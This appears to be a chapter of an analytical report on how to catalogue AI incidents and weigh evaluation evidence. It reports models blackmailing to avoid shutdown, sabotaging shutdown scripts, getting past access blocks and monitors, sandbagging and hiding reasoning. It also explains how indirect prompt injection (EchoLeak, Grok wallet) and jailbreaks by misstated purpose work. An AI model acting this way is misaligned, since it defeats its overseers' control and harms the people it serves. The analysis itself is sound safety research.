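The sheet below follows the registry, except that it has separate columns for the setting and the source of the harmful aim. The registry's disclosure class combines how an event became public with whether there was an adversary, and "in the wild" covers both an outsider who hijacks an agent and a user who misuses one, which are different cases for an argument about control.

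Kumar and colleagues coded the outcomes of EchoLeak and the Replit deletion. The codes in the remaining cells come from applying the definitions above to the public descriptions of the events.

| Entry | How it came to light | Setting | Who acted | Source of the harmful aim | Realised harm | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail test | Research demonstration | Simulated company | Agent | Debatable: the model chose the threat in a situation that researchers built | No | Whether the model would do the same outside a test |
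| EchoLeak | Responsible disclosure | Researchers' attack on a live product | Agent | An outside attacker | No, demonstrated only | Whether the model misread the hidden command or recognised it and obeyed |
| GTG-1002 spying campaign | In the wild; Anthropic reported it | Real use | Agent, under human direction | The users | Yes, on Anthropic's account | How much the operators directed each step |
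| Replit database deletion | Safety failure | Real use | Agent | None known | Yes, loss of data | What access the agent had, and which safeguards stood in its way |

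## What a failure in a controlled evaluation shows

The coding sheet records that the blackmail test took place in a simulated company, but not whether the model would do the same outside one. The transcript that made the news is not enough to answer that question. A cataloguer also needs to know how the researchers built the situation and what the model did in the runs that were not quoted.

In this respect tests have an advantage over accidents. Nobody can rerun the session in which Replit's agent deleted the database, but researchers can put a model through one scenario a hundred times, change a sentence and start again. A test entry should keep what they learned that way in five fields:

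1. *Instructions*: the wording the model received, including its goal, any pressure to reach it and any rule about what was off limits.
2. *Options left open*: whether the model could finish the task, or decline it, without misbehaving.
3. *Runs*: how many there were, and how many contained the failure.
4. *Comparison*: what happened when the researchers removed the suspected cause, or put another model in the same situation.
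5. *Signs of test awareness*: how often the model's output referred to the possibility of a test.

### The comparison with ape-language research

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lessons from a Chimp* that much of the research behind such entries cannot support strong claims. They work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Their paper is about *scheming*, in which a model covertly and strategically pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. They compare the search for scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

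Attempts to teach chimpanzees sign language seemed to go well at first. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs of American Sign Language and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Her trainers had raised her like a child and interpreted her signing generously. Nobody had worked out how often a fitting pair of signs would occur by chance. Then Herb Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, documented every interaction between a chimp called Nim and his trainers and counted the signs. He found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting Nim with the right answers. The data were also consistent with Nim having simply learned to keep signing until he was fed or tickled. Funding for the field collapsed after Terrace published his findings.

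Summerfield and colleagues see the same weaknesses in research on scheming. They say it relies on anecdotes, often lacks hypotheses and control conditions, has no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describes models in terms of beliefs and desires. They do not rule out scheming, and they say some studies avoid these faults.

Their example of an anecdote is a story about GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. In the best-known version, the model hired a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle that keeps automated programs off websites), and lied to the worker by posing as a blind person. Retellings tend to omit that a researcher, not the model, suggested using TaskRabbit. The model also could not browse the web, so the researcher did that for it. Because the prompts and transcript are not public, outsiders cannot tell whether the researcher also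 hinted at the lie.

The story establishes very little when checked against the five fields. The instructions and the number of attempts are unknown, and there was no comparison. It does show that GPT-4 could produce a plausible lie during a task, which was worth knowing in 2023, but it falls well short of showing that the model went looking for a human accomplice.

Missing controls also weaken studies that do report numbers. Some researchers told models to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects, found that the models did so, and warned governments about *sandbagging*, or deliberate underperformance. Summerfield and colleagues point out that this is what one would expect from models that follow instructions. In a study of chess, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the state of the board in 74% of its games against a strong chess program, which Summerfield and colleagues accept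 as hacking. But the study's definition of a hack also included unexpected moves, on the theory that the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, when such moves may simply be bad ones.

Some of the alarm over a failure in a controlled evaluation may come from the test's cover story. Suppose a prompt tells a model to answer as many questions as possible and also to shut itself down, and the model wavers between the two. An easy control would be to give the model the same kind of conflict about desserts, by telling it to recommend dessert A and then informing it that dessert B is better. If it wavers just as much, the shutdown result is about contradictory instructions. If it wavers much more when shutdown is at stake, the cover story did affect its behavior.

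The dispute over language is harder to settle. Summerfield and colleagues object, for example, to saying that models "understand that they are scheming". They compare a model to an actor, who can play a gangster convincingly without being inclined to violence offstage.

### A reply from the other side

A researcher who worked on the blackmail study welcomed the critique and agreed with most of its points about anecdotes and controls. The researcher added that the need for controls depends on the purpose of the test. Controls are essential for estimating how likely a model is to misbehave, because testers can get a model to show almost any tendency by asking for it. One success may be enough to establish a capability, if it was too sophisticated to be luck. In *red-teaming*, testers try to make a system fail in order to challenge a universal claim such as "this model always keeps to its specification",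 which a single failure refutes, however odd the circumstances.

This seems right, and it explains how the same result can be strong evidence for one claim and weak evidence for another. The blackmail test is strong evidence against the claim that the model would never do this. Someone who cites it as evidence of loss of control usually needs to show what the model tends to do in real use, and the test is weaker evidence for that. Problems arise when people use a red-team result to support the second kind of claim without noticing that it differs from the first.

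The reply also defends mentalistic language. If a model plays characters, and one of them is the assistant that millions of people talk to, then that character's apparent beliefs and aims matter a good deal, whatever one thinks of the model playing it. A cataloguer can avoid taking sides by recording what the model wrote and did, and keeping any claim about what it wanted in a separate field for interpretation.

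### The blackmail study

The opening entry comes from *Agentic Misalignment*, which Anthropic published in June 2025. The paper tested sixteen models from several developers. In the blackmail scenario, the model had a goal for its work, and the company's emails revealed an executive's affair and his plan to shut the model down that day.

Over 100 runs per model, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted blackmail in 96% of them, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. With 96 failures in 100 runs, the standard error is

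√(0.96 × 0.04 / 100) ≈ 0.02,

or two percentage points, which looks very precise. But the precision concerns one scenario. A hundred runs of a single prompt are not a hundred different situations, and the calculation cannot tell how the rate would move if the executive's affair were less conveniently on file.

The study included controls that separately varied two pressures, a conflict between the model's goal and the company's new direction, and the threat of replacement. Either pressure could be enough to produce blackmail. When the researchers removed both, the behaviour almost disappeared. This comparison shows that the pressures made the difference and that models do not blackmail people merely because an inbox contains a secret. The complaint about missing controls therefore has less force here than elsewhere. Explicit instructions against such conduct lowered the rates, but not to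 zero.

The entry is weakest in the field for options left open. Summerfield and colleagues note that the scenario ruled out other ways of meeting the goal and put the model under strong pressure. They write that the researchers "admit" this in supplementary material, which is a little unfair, since Anthropic also said in the main text that it had deliberately left the models no other way. Anthropic also acknowledged that it had placed the important facts close together, which may have made blackmail the obvious next step in the story, and said that it knew of no such case in real deployment.

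OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which every task could be completed without harm. The tests placed models in realistic workplace software with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol, the predecessor of GPT-6 Astra, still produced an unwanted outcome in 18.8% of cases, such as an unauthorised purchase or a data leak. When the researchers gave it the policy on when to ask users for confirmation, the rate fell to 8.0%. These failures are much less dramatic than blackmail, but they are arguably better evidence about the model's tendencies because it could have completed the tasks safely.

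### The shutdown tests and the argument about wording

In May 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, reported that some models interfered with their own shutdown. In each test, a model worked through simple mathematics problems on a computer. Partway through, it received a notice that the machine would shut down if it asked for the next problem. In some runs it disabled the shutdown script and kept working on the problems.

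When the prompt gave notice of a shutdown but no instruction about it, o3 prevented the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the prompt also asked the model to allow itself to be shut down, it still prevented the shutdown in 7 of 100. News coverage favored the second result, though it was much less frequent, because the model had disobeyed an instruction.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind then re-examined the test in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). The prompt included instructions to complete the problems and to allow the shutdown, but didn't specify which took priority. A model that put the problems first could have been resolving this conflict badly, without any drive to stay switched on. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda stated in the prompt that the shutdown took priority even over unfinished work, o3 stopped interfering.

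Palisade responded with *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), which tested more models and many more wordings. Several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown mechanism despite explicit instructions not to. The sabotage rate reached 97% in some conditions and varied with how clear the instruction was and how strongly the prompt suggested self-preservation. Models obeyed the instruction more often when it was in the user's message than when it was in the system prompt, although the system prompt's standing instructions normally carry more authority.

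Ambiguity therefore explains much of the first result but not everything that followed. The sensitivity to wording also makes any single rate hard to interpret. The ambiguity explanation is less comforting than its supporters sometimes suggest, because people often write ambiguous instructions and an off switch that works only with a carefully drafted prompt is unreliable. A fair catalogue entry is that certain models, under certain wordings, put finishing a task ahead of an instruction to allow shutdown. Describing this as "AI refuses to die" would add a claim about motive that the test cannot support, because it does not isolate one.

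### What newer models do

These models are now old. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol in most of the comparable tests OpenAI reported. The outside results, from Apollo Research and AISI, are mixed.

| Behaviour in the test | Tester | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked a planted target outside the task | OpenAI | 55.4% | 0% |
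| Worked around a warning or access barrier | OpenAI | 64% | 19% |
| Followed improper instructions on a message board | OpenAI | 52% | 0% |
| Falsified data labels | Apollo Research | 36% | 0.17% |
| Carried out an unrequested attack outside the permitted scope, in simulation | AISI | 6.3% | 29.2% |

The figures in the last row come from Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), a news report on AISI's results of 28 September. An older model, GPT-5.5, never did this. AISI gave each model a difficult cybersecurity challenge in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident and earlier attempts had failed. Other language models simulated every tool's responses, so the model being tested could not affect a real system. OpenAI's usual safeguards against such actions were off.

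Unlike the TaskRabbit story, this result includes a rate and a comparison. All three models faced the same kind of artificial situation, so the artificiality alone cannot explain the gap between them. It can still affect every rate, and it may affect the models unequally if one is more likely to recognise a simulation.

AISI also compared differently worded rules. In earlier figures that OpenAI published in the system card, Astra took the out-of-scope action in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the rules did not say whether the internet was out of bounds, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly. The headline phrase "despite being told not to" therefore fits the 0.4% result far better than the 29.2% one. Much as in the shutdown tests, clearer rules removed most of the behaviour but not all of it.

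The published accounts do not explain why the rate was 12% in one and 29.2% in the other. The scenarios, the model version or the rule for counting a completed attack may have changed. An entry should list both figures with their dates, not just the more dramatic one.

Astra asked the user for permission in 81% of cases, which neither older model ever did. It received only automated replies, and OpenAI reports that it sometimes (27%) went ahead anyway, in some cases after noting in its written reasoning that the reply was automated. This could be a better habit than the older models had, or it could mean that Astra treats an automated reply as consent. Both readings seem fair, and reporting only a rate would leave out the evidence for either.

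The ranking of the two models reverses between the first and last rows of the table, although both tests measure whether a model stays within its assigned task. OpenAI built its test after the Hugging Face incident by hiding a second target in the equipment around very hard hacking problems. It says that it did not train Astra on such hidden targets, although its training does penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. The effect of that training may have carried over to test equipment but not to outside projects on a simulated internet, or the two simulations may have differed in how real they seemed. Nobody has yet published an experiment that would decide between these explanations. The two results do show that neither test alone can support a general ranking of the models.

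Even within one test, the figure depends on the settings. The 55.4% for Sol comes from runs at maximum reasoning effort on problems OpenAI selected for their difficulty. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 48% for what appears to be the same test.

### When a model recognises a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. It may also behave worse, because nobody in a simulation can get hurt. OpenAI warns that good behaviour may not reflect real alignment, and that careless behaviour may come from the model's mistaken belief that its environment is only a simulation.

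A little algebra shows how the bias works. Let *a* be the share of runs in which the model treats the situation as a test, *t* its failure rate in those runs and *r* its failure rate in the rest. Then

observed rate = a × t + (1 − a) × r.

Anthropic's blackmail study gives an example in which awareness goes with good behaviour. In a version where Claude Opus 4 first considered whether the scenario was real, it attempted blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded that it was, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was in a test. If half the runs had fallen into each group, the observed rate would have been 30.8%, a good deal less than the 55.1% that matters for real use. (The split relies on what the model wrote, so it does not prove that the belief caused the difference.)

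A test can also overstate the danger. Suppose a model attacks outside targets only when it has correctly worked out that they are simulated. Then *r* is zero and the whole observed rate comes from the term a × t. AISI raised this possibility about its own Astra result, because Astra often considered whether the environment was simulated and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. But AISI also noted that models from other developers had wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before taking out-of-scope actions in real incidents. A model that misbehaves only when it believes its targets are simulated could therefore still do real harm if it is mistaken.

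Researchers mostly detect a model's awareness of being evaluated by reading its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before it answers. Apollo Research found remarks about being evaluated in 41.1% of Astra's samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. At Astra's maximum effort, the figure was 50.6%. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. That applies to the 0.17% in the table, which would otherwise look like one of the best results there.

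The method can err in both directions. According to OpenAI, Astra controls the content of its chain of thought better than its predecessor and less often includes incriminating information there, so a model may be aware that it is being tested without mentioning it. In another study, researchers showed models transcripts and asked whether they came from an evaluation. The models did better than chance, but Summerfield and colleagues argue that this does not establish that a model recognises when it is being evaluated itself.

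One partial remedy is to build the test from real work. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given earlier models, restored each conversation up to a certain point, and had Sol and Astra each continue it while another model simulated the tools. An automated monitor looked for actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. It flagged 73 of Sol's continuations (0.135%) and 34 of Astra's (0.063%).

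The models voiced awareness of being tested less often here than in Apollo's tests. Astra did so in 9.6% of its runs and Sol in 2.8%, both well above the 0.76% in the original traffic. When OpenAI kept only the tasks where neither model had voiced awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, which supports the comparison between the two models. The absolute rates are less certain because they depend on what the monitor catches, and the tasks came from one company's engineers.

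### Which parts of the claim a test can support

Tests give their best evidence about capability. AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with serious defences and no planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra gained the required control in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Such repeated success is unlikely to be luck, but it doesn't show whether the models have a propensity to break into networks, because they were assigned to do so.

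Even so, a success shows only what a model can do under the test's conditions. In this test the models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network in real time, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. Models can also succeed by cheating. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so an entry should record whether anyone checked how the model reached the answer. A failure proves less than a success because better tools or a bigger budget might have changed the outcome. The model may also have underperformed deliberately. OpenAI found that Astra, when told to underperform, could do so without its monitors detecting it.

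On propensity, a test supports a conditional claim. The propensity term in the chain for loss of control is P(T | C). A test estimates

P(T | C, test setting),

and the person citing it usually needs

P(T | C, deployment setting).

For almost every entry of this kind, the main question is how far the model's behaviour in the evaluation indicates what it would do in real use. The case is stronger if the model had an acceptable alternative, if the behaviour persists under clear instructions, and if it appears across scenarios written by different teams. Controls that remove one pressure at a time also help, because a cataloguer can then ask whether that pressure exists in real use. Difficult tasks, failed attempts and vague permissions are common there, while threats of replacement are presumably rare, so AISI's simulation is more relevant to practice than the blackmail scenario, even though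 its internet was invented.

In an earlier AISI exercise that affected real systems, the agents had live internet access but no explicit rules on how to use it. OpenAI reports that AISI named the lack of rules as a possible contributing cause.

Experimenters usually supply the opportunity for a failure, so a failure in a test cannot show that a real deployment would have allowed it. A test can give evidence about this if it includes the safeguard that customers will have. OpenAI did something close to this with a reviewer in its coding product, a second model that blocks commands it judges unsafe. After a refusal, Sol tried to get round the block in 5% of runs, and Astra never did. Sol mostly retried much the same command, but in 0.3% of runs it exploited gaps left by poor configuration.

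Most tests cause no damage, so they provide little evidence about whether people could undo it. The closest evidence comes from tests of monitoring. OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade its internal monitors when instructed to carry out certain acts of sabotage. This weakens the assumption that people would notice a failure in time, although the model had been told to hide.

Clean results need the same caution as failures. If a model fails in none of *n* independent runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at the usual 95% confidence level. That upper limit is about 3% after 100 runs and 0.015% after 20,000, and a rate of 0.015% would still mean about 150 failures in a million uses. These limits hold only for the scenario the researchers ran. A cataloguer who records a model's failures should also record its clean runs, with their number and setting. Otherwise,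 every model will look worse in the catalogue the more often people test it.

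## Telling security vulnerabilities from deliberate misuse, and what each shows

In the tests above, researchers built the situation in which a model misbehaved. In entries about security and misuse, the harmful aim comes from a person, or from a researcher playing the part of one. News reports tend to describe both kinds of event as hackers and AI, but they point to different weaknesses. Two questions usually separate them:

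1. Whose aim did the harmful action serve?
2. Whose system was it, meaning who had the right to direct it at that moment?

In an attack, an outsider turns someone else's system against its owner or user, as EchoLeak would have let a stranger do with an employee's assistant. Misuse occurs when the person directing the system deliberately uses it to harm someone else, as the spies did when they ran the coding tool themselves in the spying campaign.

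CSET draws much the same distinction but misclassifies some of its examples. It treats "adversarial reporting" on TikTok as misuse. Groups of people flag posts by minority influencers until the platform's moderation software removes them, whether or not the posts broke any rule. These people use TikTok, but they have no right to direct its moderation and do so by submitting false complaints, so by the two questions this is an attack. Filing it under misuse hides the fact that outsiders manipulated the platform's own software.

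CSET classes jailbreaks as attacks, although the person typing is usually the user and wants the harmful output. Jailbreaks are hard to classify because several parties have different rights over a hosted model. In CSET's example of an insurer's chatbot that runs on an OpenAI model, OpenAI is the developer, the insurer is the deployer and the insurer's customers are the users. Customers are entitled to ask about a policy, but not to switch off the insurer's restrictions. If a customer gets the chatbot to write a scam email, it makes sense to code the incident as misuse, because the chatbot did what its user wanted and the victims are other people. The jailbreak can be recorded separately as the way the customer got past a safeguard.

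Someone who can talk to a system doesn't necessarily own it. *Agents of Chaos* tested agents that both owners and non-owners could reach through email and the chat service Discord. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break the agents, partly by impersonating people. A stranger's request to such an agent is still an attack if it gets the agent to act against its owner, even if the stranger makes the request openly and hides nothing.

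### How prompt injection works

Conventional software can keep commands separate from data. A language model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and any documents the surrounding software has fetched as a single body of text, so it has to work out which parts are instructions and whose instructions to follow. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes prompt injection as exploiting this ambiguity.

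An attacker can type the hostile text directly into a chatbot. In *indirect* prompt injection, the attacker instead leaves it in a web page, document or email that another person's assistant will later read. Many office assistants search a company's files for passages relevant to a question and add them to the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. This makes the answers more useful, but anyone who can email the company may be able to add text to the prompt too.

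SQL injection, an older attack, hides database commands in text entered into a website form. Programmers can largely prevent it by enforcing a strict format that separates commands from data. Natural language has no such format, as Reddy and Gujral point out. Developers can mark external text as untrusted, filter out suspicious phrases and limit what the assistant may do after reading it. These measures help, but a model may still follow commands in marked text, and attackers can rephrase commands to avoid the filters. CSET says that a defence against one attack often fails against others of the same class, so a fix for one prompt injection is weak evidence that the next will fail.

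A model that follows an injected command has obeyed the wrong person. In arguments about loss of control, people often cite such cases alongside cases of models ignoring their users' instructions, but the two faults are nearly opposite. A model vulnerable to injection is too easy to direct, and training it to follow instructions more readily could make the problem worse unless it also got better at recognizing whose instructions to follow.

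### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by drawing on their emails and files. According to Reddy and Gujral, more than 10,000 businesses had adopted it by mid-2024. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security built a working attack on Copilot. An outsider would send an employee an email containing instructions disguised as ordinary business text. If Copilot retrieved the email when the employee later asked a question, it would put confidential information in its answer in a form that the employee's program automatically sent out.

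The attack is called "zero-click" because the employee did not have to open a link or approve anything, only use Copilot in the normal way. The researchers chained together gaps in three defences to get past them all: a filter for injected instructions, a filter on outgoing links and a restriction on which websites the program could contact. Gruss, of Aim, told Fortune (2025) that Microsoft had tried to block the attack at several points and failed because "AI is so unpredictable and the attack surface is so big".

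The researchers reported the flaw privately. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install when the public learned of it on 11 June. Reddy and Gujral report Microsoft's statement that it had no evidence that real attackers had exploited the flaw. The discoverers' own page, Aim Labs' *EchoLeak*, makes the stronger claim that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. How much the lack of evidence shows depends on how well Microsoft could search its past traffic, so a careful entry would record "no documented customer harm" and name Microsoft as the source.

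Microsoft and Aim both had an interest in how people saw the event. Microsoft had customers to reassure. Aim sold protection against this type of attack, and wrote on its page that organisations had very likely been at risk until recently. Microsoft's reassurance and Aim's warning are compatible, since a flaw can expose thousands of companies without anybody using it.

The language of the case study is harder to reconcile. Reddy and Gujral call the exploit "real-world" in their title, and in the introduction they describe EchoLeak as the first known case of prompt injection "weaponized to cause concrete data exfiltration in a production AI system". A page later, they write that coordinated disclosure prevented harm. They presumably meant that the attack worked on a real product. A cataloguer who copies only the title will probably give readers the impression that someone stole a company's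 data.

### Flaw, demonstration and exploitation

A catalogue's terms are clearer if they separate three stages. A *flaw* is a weakness, whether or not anyone knows how to use it. A *demonstration* shows that the weakness can be used, ideally on accounts and data the researchers control. EchoLeak reached this stage. An *exploitation* is an attempt to use the weakness against a party that has not agreed to take part.

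Exploitation includes unsuccessful attempts. Of the 110 records in the Agent Incident Registry that came from attacks or attempts in the wild, 18 involve no realised harm. Kumar and colleagues also list five records that began as research or responsible disclosure but had real consequences. In one, a research demonstration ran code on the machines of 16 people who had not consented. In another, Copilot returned the cached contents of private code repositories, including working passwords or keys.

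If a company discovered in 2027 that a thief had used EchoLeak against it before the fix, the theft would be a second entry under the registry's rule. That entry should link to the flaw's entry.

EchoLeak and the imagined theft would be two records of one weakness in one product. Without the link between them, someone counting the entries might take them as two independent signs that office assistants are insecure.

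### What vulnerability databases record

Security researchers recorded flaws systematically long before anyone catalogued AI incidents. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is a public list that gives each known flaw an identifier, so that everyone fixing it can refer to the same thing. EchoLeak is listed as CVE-2025-32711. Its record, which GCVE (2025) republishes, names the affected product and describes the flaw in one sentence as "Ai command injection". The record puts the flaw in a broad class of injection weaknesses that also covers conventional software.

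The record contains two severity scores. Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10, or critical, while the United States' National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, or high. Both used the same scoring system and gave the same figure, 3.9, for how easy the flaw was to exploit. They disagreed about its effects. Microsoft judged that the damage could spread beyond the component that contained the flaw, and that an attacker might also alter some information. The system adds a multiplier when damage can spread in this way:

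Microsoft: 1.08 × (3.9 + 4.7) ≈ 9.3

National Vulnerability Database: 3.9 + 3.6 = 7.5

Neither figure measures harm that occurred. A flaw that nobody exploited can score higher than one that led to a theft, so copying these scores into a catalogue's "severity" column next to deaths and deleted databases mixes possible damage with actual damage.

A separate field in the record reads "Exploitation: none". The United States' cybersecurity agency made that assessment on 14 June 2025, three days after the flaw became public. A cataloguer should copy the date along with the value, because the assessment reflects what the agency knew at the time.

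*Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) compares several other resources. MITRE ATLAS, run by the American non-profit MITRE, organises knowledge by the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI. It helps people understand how an attack works and recognise the same method elsewhere. Incident databases mainly record what happened and who was affected. Krawczyk and colleagues found that entries in the AI Incident Database (AIID) reliably include basic details, such as the alleged deployer and the harmed parties, but often leave the optional fields for technical causes empty.

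| Resource | Usual unit | Useful for a case like EchoLeak | Usual gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE | A flaw in a product | Identifier, type of weakness, possible severity | Victims, and how the model handled the command |
| MITRE ATLAS | An attacker's technique | Comparison with other prompt injections | Harm in a particular case |
| AIID | An incident or issue | Deployer, and parties harmed or at risk | Technical cause |
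| Agent Incident Registry | A disclosed event or flaw | Whether harm was realised, and who acted | How safeguards performed |

The word "vulnerability" has no fixed meaning in this field. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) covers ethics and performance as well as security. One of its reports describes a language model that rated the neutral sentence "This film was filmed in [country]" differently depending on the country. Anyone might run into this bias, and it involves no attacker and no owner to defend. Importing all of AVID into a catalogue as security flaws would therefore be a mistake.

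A catalogue can combine these resources without treating their entries as the same kind of record. Its entry for EchoLeak would take the identifier from CVE and the technique from ATLAS, then add fields for the outcome and whether the flaw was still open.

### Two wallets

Prompt injection has also led to real losses. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* describes how an attacker's reply on X got Grok, xAI's chatbot, to issue a payment instruction to Bankr, a cryptocurrency service. Bankr then transferred three billion tokens, worth about $174,000 at the time, to the attacker, who quickly sold them.

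In this case, the transfer served the outsider's aim, and the outsider had no right to direct Grok or the wallet. The outsider used Grok to commit the theft, although the headline's phrase "Tricked Into Stealing" makes Grok sound like the thief. The model and Bankr both contributed to the opportunity. Bankr had automatically created a wallet for Grok's account, as it does for any account that interacts with it, and whoever controlled the account controlled the wallet. A posted message could therefore move a large sum.

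A second case looks similar but is harder to classify. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes an agent in charge of a stock of cryptocurrency tokens. A stranger asked it for 4 SOL, about $320 in another cryptocurrency. The agent sent 5.2% of the token's total supply, worth about $270,000, and the token's price fell by 60%. The paper says the stranger "social-engineered" the agent. It attributes the loss to misalignment and poor resistance to manipulation, together with the agent's access to money, and does not claim that the agent was scheming.

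In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, the agent's owner, pashpashpash, gives a different explanation of what is almost certainly the same event. He says it was neither an exploit nor a prompt injection. The agent, Lobstar Wilde, had developed a habit of sending small gifts to people who begged from it online. After a software error, the owner had to start a new session, which erased the agent's memory of its earlier conversations. The agent read old transcripts and resumed the habit, but no longer had a record that strangers had given it 52 million tokens.

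When the stranger asked for money to treat an uncle's tetanus, the agent bought about $300 worth of tokens to give away. It checked its wallet only after the purchase, mistook the full balance of 52 million tokens for the ones it had just bought, and sent them all.

The owner put the loss at $450,000, while ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, put it at about $250,000. The two estimates may come from different times in a volatile market. By these estimates, the stranger received roughly 800 to 1,400 times what he had asked for.

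That gap makes it misleading to treat this as another case like the Grok theft. The stranger may have lied to get $320, which would make that part of the loss a small attack, but nobody asked for the rest. Someone who knew how to empty the wallet is unlikely to have requested only 4 SOL, so the size of the request supports the owner's explanation, even though he was fond of the project and had a reason to make its failure entertaining. If he is right, the message triggered the transfer, but a bookkeeping error caused almost all of the loss.

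"Talked into sending $270,000" is therefore a poor summary. A fair entry would list the stranger's request as the trigger and the mistaken balance as the owner's explanation of the amount, and mark the cause as disputed. Either way, the agent showed poor judgement, because it paid out on a story it had not checked and did not compare the amount it was sending with the amount it had meant to give. People had also given it control of the wallet without a limit that would have stopped the transfer.

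Even the agent's instructions are uncertain. The owner says he told it to be itself and have fun, while ForkLog reports that he asked it to turn $50,000 into $1 million. Giving away money fits the first instruction better than the second.

The owner reports that the token's total market value recovered within an hour and that fees from the publicity left the wallet with more than $300,000. Neither the recovery nor the fees reversed the transfer, and anyone who sold during the fall may have taken a permanent loss.

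### The GTG-1002 campaign

The human aim is clearer in the spying campaign. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that it had detected the campaign in mid-September and was highly confident that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to target about thirty organisations and broke into a small number of them.

According to Anthropic, human operators chose the targets and built the framework that ran Claude. They also approved perhaps four to six important steps in each operation, such as moving from reconnaissance to an active attack, using stolen credentials and deciding what data to take. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, including searching for weaknesses, testing ways in and sorting through stolen information. The operators got round Claude's safeguards by misrepresenting the purpose of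 the work and dividing it into parts that looked harmless.

The percentage has attracted more attention than it deserves. It measures how much of the work the model did, not how much control it had. Even when a model does 90% of the work, performing thousands of operations while a person makes five decisions, that person can still determine whom to attack and what to steal.

Anthropic also reported that Claude overstated its findings and sometimes made things up, for example by claiming to have credentials that did not work, so the operators had to check its results. This detail counts against the idea that the attack was fully autonomous, and Anthropic had no obvious commercial reason to invent it.

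Security researchers criticised the report soon after it appeared. Some objected that Anthropic had not published indicators of compromise, the technical traces, such as internet addresses or file signatures, that other defenders can look for in their own systems. Without them, outsiders could not easily check the account or search for related attacks. Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group doubted that attackers could get so much more cooperation from these models than everyone else did. Kevin Beaumont, an independent security researcher, argued that the attackers were not doing anything new. Others pointed out that few break-ins had succeeded and that existing tools could automate much of an attack.

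The missing indicators weaken confidence in the whole account, since Anthropic was both the main source and the seller of the tool. The argument about novelty weakens the campaign as evidence of capability, but not as evidence of misuse. CSET recommends judging misuse by how much a model adds to the methods people already have. The campaign has no comparison group of equally skilled spies working without Claude, so nobody can say how many of the break-ins depended on it.

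Tentler's doubt is harder to assess. Some users may well have found the model more restrictive than the spies did, because a false but plausible purpose can change how a model responds. But the public evidence doesn't show how often Claude refused the spies before it complied. I would put "high, according to Anthropic" in the autonomy field and leave the exact percentage in the notes.

GPT-6 Astra's results on AISI's simulated network are firmer evidence of what a current model can do than a contested account of a 2025 campaign, so much of this dispute no longer matters for judging capability. The campaign is still useful as evidence that determined people got a commercial model to help them in practice.

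### A 2026 theft with a person as the target

The OECD monitor's *North Korean Hackers Use AI-Enhanced Social Engineering to Steal $100K from Zerion* (2026) reports a more recent case of misuse, in which hackers linked to North Korea used AI-generated messages and impersonations to deceive employees of Zerion, a cryptocurrency company. The hackers obtained credentials and private keys, then took about $100,000 from the company's internal wallets. Customers' funds were unaffected.

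The accounts of the Zerion and Lobstar Wilde incidents both use the term *social engineering*, which means getting access or money by deceiving someone. A catalogue search for "AI social engineering" would return both, but only the Zerion case, in which people used AI to deceive other people, is misuse of an AI system by the people directing it. In the Lobstar Wilde case, a person may have deceived the AI.

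The Zerion entry provides limited evidence about models. The OECD's summary, which is labelled as AI-generated, leaves out which model was used, how much of the deception the model produced and whether it refused any requests. The method was not new, since CSET notes that Microsoft and OpenAI had already reported state-sponsored hackers, some of them North Korean, using ChatGPT for the same purpose. A cataloguer should consult Zerion's own account of the theft before coding anything beyond the human aim and the reported loss.

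### What the two categories support

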